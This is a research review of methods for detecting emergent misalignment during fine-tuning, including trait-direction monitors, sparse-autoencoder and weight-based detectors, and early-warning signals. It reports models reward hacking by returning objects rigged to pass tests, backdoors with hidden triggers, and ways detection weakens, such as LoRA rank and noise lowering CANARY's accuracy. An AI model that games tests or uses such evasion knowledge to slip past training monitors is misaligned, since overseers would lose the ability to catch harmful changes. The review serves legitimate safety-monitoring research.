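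The error rates depended heavily on the choice of regressor. With boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, the same seven readings gave 2.3% misses but 11.6% false alarms. Ridge regression, a linear method, gave 16.6% misses and 21.1% false alarms. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest. Its accuracy there was at most about one point higher than the others', and its AUROC was lower than that of boosted trees (0.889 against 0.916). Choosing the regressor by AUROC would have led to 29 false alarms instead of 5.

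The table compares the seven traits with other inputs to the regressor, on the same held-out checkpoints.

| Input | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona direction | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
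| Distance along the main drift axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components of the shift | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Seven components chosen to predict misalignment | Ridge | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | Boosted trees | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
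| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | Ridge | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The miss rates exaggerate the differences in how well these inputs rank checkpoints. Boosted trees trained on the sparse-autoencoder features put only 2.5% of pairs of dangerous and safe checkpoints in the wrong order, compared with 1.1% for those trained on the seven traits. The sparse-autoencoder version still missed 42% of dangerous checkpoints because its predictions for them were too low to cross the 6% threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of these, but a developer would need labelled runs on the new data to know how far to lower it. A monitor whose threshold carries over to new data therefore has a practical advantage.

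The most natural alternative is the persona vector, because it needs only one direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found that a model's shift along such a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it then expressed the trait, and they proposed using the vectors to screen datasets before training. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector from the published prompts, using 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses for each model. This monitor caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The comparison slightly favours the seven-trait monitor, because the persona readings came from only 20 prompts per checkpoint instead of 115. Still, the length of the activation shift, which uses no behaviour direction, ranked checkpoints better than the persona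 vector did.

The researchers removed the seven traits one at a time, using only calibration data to decide which to drop. The last one left was honesty, and a random forest using honesty alone missed just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. This suggests that the choice of direction matters more than the number of directions, although the figure doesn't include false alarms, which might be more frequent with honesty alone.

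As a further control, the researchers used a similar procedure to extract seven directions for qualities such as verbosity, humour and warmth. A random forest trained on these missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one trained on seven random directions missed 43.9%. Fine-tuning moves the activations along almost any direction, which explains why even the forest trained on random directions caught more than half. The alignment traits improve detection beyond what these controls achieve.

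The comparison with sparse autoencoders is less conclusive because each autoencoder had only 256 features and trained for a few seconds on a small sample of the base model's activations. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used one with 2 million features, trained on activations from the base model of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found a "toxic persona" feature that can predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. A large autoencoder might do much better than the small ones in the table, but it would take far more compute to train.

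### One dominant axis of drift

The main drift axis comes from the last checkpoints of the 48 calibration runs and accounts for 78.6% of the variance in the seven readings. As models drifted along it, their harmlessness and helpfulness readings fell most, honesty and corrigibility fell less, and confidence, power-seeking and sycophancy rose. Leaving out any one of the four calibration datasets barely changed the axis's direction (the cosine with the original was at least 0.989).

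Some of this dominance comes from the overlap between the trait directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the model drifts at random, the leading axis of the two readings carries (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75% of the variance instead of 50%. Nghiem and colleagues corrected for this by whitening the readings. If G is the matrix of dot products between the trait directions and Δ is the vector of seven readings, the whitened readings are

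Δ′ = G^(−1/2) Δ

In the two-direction example, the correction restores the 50% share. On the real data, the leading axis still accounted for 67 to 98% of the variance within each model, but its share across all four models fell from 78.6% to 56.9%. If the seven readings were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each axis would account for about 14%, so a weaker shared axis remains after the correction.

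The researchers then ran PCA on the activation shifts without using the traits. The leading axis accounted for 37% of the variance in Mistral and up to 78% in Gemma, while random drift of the same size rarely exceeded 13 to 24%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each model's 12 calibration runs were three repeats of four datasets, and repeats tend to drift the same way. In the study's full fine-tuning runs, the drift directions of repeats had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. If four datasets pushed a model equally far in four perpendicular directions, with identical repeats, PCA would still put a third of the variance on each of three axes, which is only slightly below Mistral's 37%.

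The shared axis does not appear to cause misalignment. Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier found a direction that steers Qwen 2.5 14B towards misalignment. When Nghiem and colleagues extracted their seven traits from the same model, only 0.34% of that direction's squared length lay in the space the traits span, which they judged indistinguishable from the result for a random direction. The monitor probably detects something that accompanies misalignment in these runs. That is enough for an alarm, but a correlation could fail more easily than a causal link when the training changes.

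The axis alone is also a mediocre detector, with a miss rate of 18.9%. It could not distinguish the two Llama runs described earlier, whose trait profiles differed in other ways.

### Why it did worse on its own calibration data

This monitor did worse on the kind of data it was built from than on new data, which is the reverse of what normally happens. When the researchers trained it on two seeds of every calibration run and tested it on the third, it missed 8.4% of dangerous checkpoints, even though its training had included every dataset. With the danger line at 5% instead of 6%, it would have missed 16%.

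The monitor did much worse when it was trained on three of the calibration datasets and tested on the fourth. Its balanced accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 98.1% on the held-out datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of dangerous checkpoints caught and the share of safe checkpoints passed, so guessing gives 50%.

Most of the errors came from bad medical advice. Without it in the calibration data, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In Mistral, by contrast, fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which the researchers had included as a harmless control, pushed the model over the 6% threshold at nine checkpoints. The monitor missed all nine when it had not trained on that dataset.

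The monitor was bound to fail on Qwen and Gemma, whatever their activations looked like. A random forest's prediction is an average of rates in its training data, so it can never exceed the highest rate there. Once bad medical advice was removed, neither model had a calibration checkpoint above 6%, which was too low for the monitor to raise an alarm.

In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues tested this dependence by holding out all three harmful-advice datasets for testing, first with the reckless-sports dataset in the calibration data and then without it.

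| Model | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, with sports | Missed | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, without sports | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |
| All four | 164 | 7.6% | 68 | 68.0% |

The monitor stayed reliable on Mistral because the model's other runs, mainly on insecure code and obedient answers, supplied plenty of dangerous checkpoints. So the calibration data need not include the kind of harm the monitor will later need to detect, but they must include some kind that misaligns the model. A developer who wants this monitor has to misalign copies of the model on purpose and check that it worked, because insecure code, the standard choice, would not have been enough for Qwen or Gemma.

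The 7.6% miss rate is a better guide than the headline 1.8% for kinds of harm missing from the calibration data. Both harmful datasets in the main test consisted of bad advice, and the monitor had already been trained on bad medical advice, so the 1.8% is the miss rate for a familiar kind of harm in new subjects. When the researchers tested the original monitor on reckless sports stories, which are less similar to the medical advice, it missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints.

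### What an independent test found

No other group appears to have replicated the calibrated alarm. Kaplan came closest, using the published code to take the seven internal readings in the medical-advice experiment described earlier, but did not test the regressor that turns those readings into an alarm.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the power-seeking reading reached 20% of its full shift (the difference between training on only harmful and only correct answers) when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 49% at half, 71% at three-quarters and 94% at nine-tenths. The readings for the other traits shifted similarly. This helps confirm the original study's findings, because the directions came from a model that study had not used. However, when only 7.5% of the answers were harmful, the power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility readings barely moved.

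Kaplan also found the readings "sensitive but not specific". Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful content moved it further. If that further shift is one unit, correct advice puts the reading at about 2 and entirely harmful advice puts it at about 3. Two runs on the same harmful data with different seeds differed by 0.16 units, so a developer who knows what reading harmless training produces can easily tell these extremes apart. A dataset that is one-quarter harmful would put the reading at about 2.2, which is hard to distinguish from a harmless run on this trait alone, given the variation between seeds.

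## Can it catch a change that nobody named in advance?

Monitoring can do this in part. Several detectors work without a list of traits to look for, and in tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters they have caught poisoned training data and hidden triggers. But most of them show that a model has changed without showing whether the change is harmful, and researchers have tried them on only a few kinds of harm.

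A monitor with fixed trait directions detects only movement along them. If fine-tuning shifted the average activation in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, only about 4% of the shift's length would fall within the span of seven trait directions. The shifts caused by harmful training aren't random, and the seven traits did well on new kinds of bad advice, but an unforeseen behaviour might cause little movement along their directions.

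Monitoring can also miss a change that its prompts don't bring out. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd word. A set of 115 neutral prompts would almost certainly not contain the trigger, and Nghiem and colleagues offer no guarantee against backdoors.

In the comparison described earlier, directions taken from the drift itself did much worse than the seven named traits. With nonlinear regressors, the seven principal components of the activation shift missed 49 to 59% of dangerous checkpoints. However, the test measured only misalignment, and the researchers had chosen the traits with misalignment in mind.

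### Filtering the difference between two models

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, scores a checkpoint by comparing it with the model it started from. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features from a learned dictionary. It has four steps:

1. Run an unlabelled prompt x through both models, record the activation at the last token in one middle layer, and subtract to get the difference Δh(x).
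2. Encode the difference with a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model.
3. Set to zero the features that seem to reflect style, such as formatting and punctuation. These are the ones that fall most when the difference between the models is exaggerated.
4. Decode what remains and take its squared length.

In symbols, the score is

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖²

The checkpoint's score is the average over 10 to 30 prompts. An alarm goes off if the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for a fine-tune known to be clean.

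Parekh tested the method by mixing harmful medical advice into good advice. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 at every share of harmful data from 1 to 20%. The other three models were tested only at shares above 1%. At 5%, three of the four models reached at least 0.95, while SmolLM2-1.7B reached about 0.82. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, which seems at odds with the large benign drift in the seven-trait study.

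The score also helps identify which prompts draw harmful answers. The highest-scoring prompts drew them 97% of the time, compared with 23% for those in the middle of the ranking.

Parekh derives a detection limit, the smallest share of harmful data that the method can find. Suppose prompt scores have a standard deviation of σ, and each unit of harmful share r raises their average by c. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(cr/(σ√2)). Solving for the share that gives a target AUROC of A yields

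r* = Φ⁻¹(A) × σ√2 / c

For the Qwen model, the paper gives σ = 0.59, c ≈ 25 and a limit of about 0.3%. But with these values and a target AUROC of 0.95, the formula gives 5.5%. At 0.3%, the AUROC would be 0.54, barely better than chance.

The formula also assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, and the measurements contradict this. The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations at a share of 1% and 3.67 at 20%, an increase of only 12% for twenty times as much harmful data. The score apparently depends more on whether harmful data is present than on how much there is, so the formula is a poor guide to what the method would miss.

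Rewriting the harmful answers in calm clinical language to disguise them left the AUROC at 1.000. Adding noise to the weight updates lowered it to between 0.95 and 0.98, and training with rank-4 LoRA lowered it to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh considers LoRA self-defeating as a way to evade detection because a small adapter also limits the harm an attacker can implant. But the harmful runs in Nghiem and colleagues' main experiment all used LoRA, at rank 16. LoRA is also a standard way to fine-tune, so detection would be weaker even when nobody is trying to evade it.

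All four models have between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters, and the only harmful data is medical advice. The method needs no labelled prompts, but someone has to vouch for the starting model and for the clean fine-tune used to set the threshold.

It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributes. Parekh compared CANARY with simpler measures only on a different task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. CANARY and the divergence between the two models' output probabilities both scored 0.96, while the length of the activation difference scored 0.88.

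### Does the dictionary survive fine-tuning?

A dictionary learned before training may fit the trained model badly. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* by training sparse autoencoders on six base models and applying them to the corresponding chat models. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to explain rose by 7 to 8%. Switching the text from web pages to chats added about 5%, while switching the model added only 2 to 3%.

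The dictionary still fitted, but different features were active. The researchers looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of all tokens. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation uses 100 features, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

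Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new contexts, which they call feature drift. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut that model's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%.

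A developer who had picked out "danger" features before training would therefore have missed most of the features that refusal came to depend on. Monitoring the whole dictionary avoids that problem but also picks up harmless changes.

Those harmless changes can be large. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* tracked them in Gemma 3 1B during full fine-tuning on tasks not meant to cause harm. The table gives the cosine similarity with the original model after 2,000 training examples, first for raw activations and then for the features of a frozen dictionary.

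| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

The raw similarities stay high partly because a few large coordinates dominate them. If an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the second coordinate has reversed, but the cosine is still 0.98. Features, by contrast, can exaggerate change, because a tiny shift can push one across the threshold at which it switches on. Applying random shifts of the same size would show how much of the decay this threshold effect explains.

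The decay was greatest in the late layer, layer 22, where between 59 and 81% of the drop happened within the first 400 examples. The size of the decay is also a poor guide to what the model learned, since mathematics and refusal training ended at almost the same value. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever features drifted would have flagged all three runs.

Unlike these studies, CANARY uses its dictionary to encode the difference between two activations. This can miss changes, because the autoencoder learned from whole activations. Suppose a feature switches on only above a value of 2, and training raises its input from 3 to 4. Encoding each activation and then subtracting gives a change of 1, but encoding the difference gives 0 because 1 is below the threshold.

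*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) measured how well a public dictionary for the base model, Gemma 2 9B, reconstructs the activation differences from LoRA adapters. Four adapters of different ranks, each examined at six layers, gave 24 sets of differences. The reconstruction error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times as long as the difference itself, which is worse than guessing zero every time (a ratio of 1). New dictionaries trained on the differences lowered the ratio to between 0.34 and 0.65.

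These figures cast doubt on the claim that the filter isolates meaningful changes. They don't refute CANARY's results, because they come from a different autoencoder and because a score can separate two groups without reconstructing anything accurately. Parekh reports that the autoencoders explained 74 to 88% of the variance, but that figure is for the base model's ordinary activations.

Prasanth K goes further and argues that LoRA creates features largely absent from the base dictionary. The evidence is weak because the new features match the base dictionary about as well as random directions would. Their closest matches had an average cosine of about 0.07, and the best of 16,384 random matches in this space averages 0.067. The main subspaces of the two dictionaries were 74 degrees apart on average, compared with about 77 for random subspaces of the same size. LoRA may have created new features,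 or many entries in the new dictionaries may have stayed close to their random starting values.

### Directions from the weight change

The weight change itself can supply directions without any prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the starting model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the change into a sum of simple parts:

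ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input a, the layer's output changes by σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …, so the vectors u with the largest σ are the directions in which training changed the output most. The method keeps the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. It then runs ordinary user traffic through the model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. If an input's similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range, the method raises an alarm and widens that range to include it.

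The false-positive bound follows from a ranking argument. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs and another ordinary one arrives. If all n come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest similarity to a given direction, so the newest sets a record high with probability 1/n. The same holds for a record low. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2/n for one direction, and for t directions it is at most the sum of their chances:

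false positive rate ≤ 2t/n

With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, t is 1,280, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% takes 256,000 inputs. False alarms become rarer after that but never stop, and the bound would still allow about 3,500 over the next 744,000 inputs.

In practice the method needs far less data than the bound implies, because an unusual input tends to break several ranges at once and the bound counts each break separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhong and Raghunathan plot the measured rate beside curves of 200/n and 500/n, which reach 1% after 20,000 and 50,000 inputs. The argument fails if the traffic changes. For example, many users writing in a new language could break many ranges even though nothing is wrong.

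Nine experiments tested the method on backdoored models, covering three training methods and several kinds of trigger. In eight of them, the method flagged 93 to 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers suspected that the trigger words in that model, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in ordinary traffic, but retraining it with rarer words raised the figure only to 70%. False positive rates on held-out traffic were 0.2 to 0.7%.

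Results varied more for models trained to forget a subject. The method flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one such model and 95% of harmful conversations in another, but only 36% of conversations about hazardous biology and computer security in a third.

Using separate directions helped. On five models with backdoors planted during training on human feedback, the method flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor, which flagged inputs whose activations had moved unusually far from the starting model's, caught 11.5 to 97.4%. The simpler monitor also flagged 39 to 85% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. Safety training had apparently changed the models' responses to these requests too, and a single measure of distance can't distinguish a protective change from a dangerous one.

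The main limitation of Watch the Weights for overseeing training is that it flags inputs rather than checkpoints, so it can't raise an alarm about a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. Its ranges also widen, so a trigger that has caused one alarm may not cause another. A developer could avoid this by freezing the ranges after calibration, but the false positive rate would then stop falling.

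### Comparing the shape of activations

Other label-free measures ignore individual directions and compare the overall arrangement of activations. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same n inputs, one row per input. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average row from each and computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale. Procrustes distance instead finds the rotation R that best aligns X with Y and measures what remains, ‖XR − Y‖.

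CKA can miss changes that matter for safety. It subtracts the average activations, so it is unaffected by a uniform shift along a behaviour direction, which is what projection drift measures. It also gives most weight to high-variance directions. If activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and training replaces the second with unrelated values, CKA is still 0.9999.

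Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes Shesha, which uses the pairwise distances between inputs. The basic version splits the coordinates of one model's activations into two random halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half, and takes the rank correlation of the two lists. The average over 30 splits measures how consistently the model arranges its inputs. To compare a base model with its chat version, Raju instead computes

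drift = 1 − rank correlation of the two models' distances

Across 23 such pairs, the average drift was 25.1% when measured with Shesha and 12.9% with CKA. The two scales aren't comparable, although Raju treats the larger number as evidence of greater sensitivity. The drift formula also loses the basic version's sensitivity to rotation, because rotating all the activations together leaves every cosine distance unchanged.

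The false-alarm comparison has a similar problem, because it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 5% drift, Procrustes raised an alarm in roughly 40% of cases where the model's accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, compared with about 7% for both Shesha and CKA. A higher threshold for Procrustes would remove many of those alarms. Across all thresholds, the three measures are almost tied, with AUROCs of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. At a false positive rate of 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of real declines and Procrustes 85.4%.

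In all these tests, a "real decline" meant lower accuracy at classifying text after Raju had added noise, compressed the weights or inserted LoRA changes. None of the tests measured misbehaviour, and a model that has started giving dangerous advice may still classify film reviews as well as before. These results therefore support using Shesha to detect damage to a model's abilities, but not yet to detect misalignment.

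## Does the internal signal move before the behaviour does?

In supervised fine-tuning, the internal signal usually moves at about the same time as the behaviour. Most of the seven-trait monitor's alarms came at the checkpoint where the measured rate of misaligned answers first passed 6%. A monitor with this timing saves money because the developer can skip behavioural tests at checkpoints where it raises no alarm, but it leaves no time to act before the model becomes misaligned. The best evidence for advance warning comes from reinforcement learning, where the warning depended little on reading activations.

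### Lead times in fine-tuning runs

Nghiem and colleagues define lead time as the step at which measured misalignment first passes 6%, minus the step at which the monitor's prediction does. The alarm came early in 4 of the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and late in 4. The median lead was zero, the mean was 0.4 steps, and the range was from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so the experiment could not detect a lead of a few steps.

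The error counts for each model and dataset imply that the alarm came one checkpoint early in all three Llama runs on financial advice and one checkpoint late in all three Gemma runs on misinformation. The other two mistimed alarms were in Qwen runs on financial advice, where one came two checkpoints early and the other came one checkpoint late. The agreement between seeds for Llama and Gemma suggests that the monitor slightly overestimates misalignment in some settings and underestimates it in others. A monitor that overestimates misalignment will sound the alarm early even if the activations contain no information about future behaviour.

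The monitor is also unlikely to warn far in advance, because it was trained to predict the current rate of misaligned answers. Perfect predictions would change at the same time as the behaviour. To test for earlier warning, a developer could train the monitor to predict the rate 20 steps later, then check whether it is more accurate than a forecast based on current behaviour alone.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether the first training step could predict later changes in behaviour. It measured behaviour as the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers minus that of matching aligned answers. This margin changes smoothly and can shift before the model writes a misaligned answer. For each group of test prompts, the paper calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning would move the margin. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with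 how far the margin actually moved, even at step 375.

However, the forecast mostly identifies prompts whose margin moves easily under any training. Harmless chat data pushed the margin towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. The relationship was also as steep at step 20 as at step 375, so nearly all the movement it predicts happened in the first 20 steps. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. These results help a developer choose sensitive test questions, but not predict when a training run will go wrong.

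### Abrupt or gradual?

A simple threshold on each reading will catch sudden harmful drift about as fast as any other test. If the drift builds up slowly, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test can detect it sooner than a threshold would, and there may be time to intervene.

Counting answers as misaligned when they score below a cutoff can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose the average score a judge gives falls by 10 points per checkpoint, scores at each checkpoint are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 15, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30.

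| Checkpoint | Average score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 80 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 70 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 60 | 2% |
| 4 | 50 | 9% |
| 5 | 40 | 25% |
| 6 | 30 | 50% |

The average falls steadily, but the misaligned share stays near zero for several checkpoints and then rises sharply. An internal reading that followed the average would already be halfway through its range at checkpoint 3, while the model still passed a 6% test. Some reported cases of an internal signal moving before behaviour may arise this way. These early signals can still be useful if the developer knows which readings are dangerous.

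Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal transition in 2025 while training very small LoRA adapters on harmful advice. In a speculative theory paper, *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Truong (2026) attributes a more useful finding to Arnold and Lörch, that the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) peaked well before the behaviour changed. If that held generally, a developer could get an early warning from a number that training software often records anyway.

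Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found no such reliable signal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. To find turning points, they compared the LoRA weights v at each step t with those five steps earlier and later:

turn = cosine between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. The gradient norm also had an isolated spike near step 200. Otherwise, the path of the weights oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

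These results are evidence against using LoRA rotation or gradient norms as an alarm. They are much weaker evidence about trait monitoring, because Rao and colleagues measured adapter weights and never projected activations onto behaviour directions. Their measure also doesn't show where the weights are heading, so a model moving in a straight line towards misalignment would score −1 throughout. The study covers one model and mainly one subject, and it appears to compare the spike in a rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a rank-32 adapter.

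The same experiments show how an abrupt change in behaviour can mislead. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further harmful training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### Weights that drift before safety collapses

A gradual internal change can come before a sudden loss of safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions from a dataset called Dolly. They first made a "danger direction" in weight space by training a copy of the model on harmful examples and subtracting the original weights. They then tracked how far the weights θₜ had moved along it:

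p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

where V is the danger direction. Early in training, this projection rose from 0 to 6.0 while the model's safety score, assigned by another model, fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the safety score collapsed to below 1.0. An alarm at a projection of 5, say, would have come before most of the damage.

This pattern is less clear in other models. Llama 2 7B also declined in two phases on both datasets tested, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only on Dolly. Its decline on Alpaca, another set of harmless instructions, was more even. The dangerous level is also hard to know in advance. The Qwen projection ended at about 8 and the safety score at 3.8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples, compared with about 12 and −0.3 with 50,000.

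The danger direction may also not be specific to danger. Wang and colleagues made it with supervised fine-tuning, which they also used for the harmless runs, so part of the shared movement may come from the method. They made a matching "safety direction" with preference optimisation instead, and movement along it stayed near zero. A control direction from supervised fine-tuning on other harmless data would show how much of the drift relates to danger. The study measured weights, so it does not show whether projections of activations would give the same warning.

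### Signals that came before reward hacking

The internal signal most clearly moved before the behaviour in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The model could cheat, for instance by returning an object coded to compare as equal to any correct answer. Sustained cheating began at about step 164, where "sustained" means that the model cheated in at least 25% of solutions in two consecutive evaluations.

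The researchers tracked three abilities that help a model cheat. They measured each one by looking for it in the model's written reasoning during training, by questioning the model about fixed solutions, and by reading the model's activations just before it answered. The table compares the last two measures.

| Ability | Step when it appeared in activations | Step when it appeared in answers |
|---|---|---|
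| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

The activations changed 68 to 142 steps before sustained cheating began, but only 4 to 7 steps before the model's own answers changed. Nearly all the warning came from tracking skills that cheating requires, and a developer could have got most of it by asking the model questions. The activation directions came from step 200, after cheating had become common, so nobody could have used them at step 22 of that run. Directions from an earlier run might work, but they would need testing. The lead is measured to the point where cheating became frequent, and in one of the paper's examples the model was already using the exploit at step 40.

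The question-based score measures how often the model shows all three abilities when asked about solutions that cheat. It passed a harder test by predicting later cheating even among checkpoints where the model rarely cheated. When the current rate was below 5%, checkpoints with a low score cheated 5% of the time 20 steps later, and those with a high score 37%. The score therefore adds information beyond current behaviour. Trait monitors need to pass the same test before anyone can call them early warnings.

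A model can have a high score and still rarely cheat. When the researchers switched to a complete set of tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3% while the score barely changed. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, so the model had kept the ability to cheat.

"Early" has another meaning in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which detects cheating in a single response before its text appears. That could help block a bad response, but it doesn't predict the effects of further training.

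### A change that reasoning hides

Kaplan's medical-advice experiment, described earlier, found a large gap between internal readings and behaviour in Qwen3.5-9B when reasoning was on. The experiment trained each copy of the model on answers to the same 6,000 questions, varying the share of harmful answers. The main behavioural test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to check whether the model would seek more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Declining to do so counted as aligned. The table shows how many percentage points the aligned rate fell compared with a copy trained only on correct answers, and the share of answers to new medical questions that were harmful.

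| Harmful training data | Power-seeking reading, % of full shift | Fall in aligned rate, reasoning off | Fall in aligned rate, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 71 | 30.4 | 1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 94 | 36.1 | 8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 100 | 42.9 | 12.1 | 54% | 7% |

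With reasoning on, the test detected no fall up to a harmful share of 75%. With reasoning off, the fall at that share was 71% of its full size, the same as for the internal reading. At shares of 25, 50 and 90%, the reading was 9 to 14 percentage points ahead of the behaviour on this scale, but this gap is smaller than the 16-point difference between two training runs with different seeds. Within the precision of this experiment, the reading and the reasoning-off behaviour therefore changed together.

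This agreement is less surprising because Kaplan took the internal readings from the prompt alone, with reasoning switched off. The readings reflect the model's state before it has reasoned, and may be a poor guide to the answer it gives afterwards.

A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75% model, the fall was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens of it, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the change. The fall was about 15 points with filler and 23 without it, but this effect is uncertain.

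Kaplan also checked whether the model was hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers. At a harmful share of 75%, only 6 of 349 replies combined the two. The check was rough because the model that classified the reasoning had been validated only on answers.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Finally, reasoning raises the aligned rate of every copy, which leaves less room for differences near the top of the scale. That last effect is too small to explain a gap of 30 points.

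### Early warning, hidden change or false alarm?

At a harmful share of 75%, the result is best described as a hidden change, because turning reasoning off exposes it. An alarm would look false to an operator who always leaves reasoning on, because the aligned rate probably fell by less than about 3 points, if at all.

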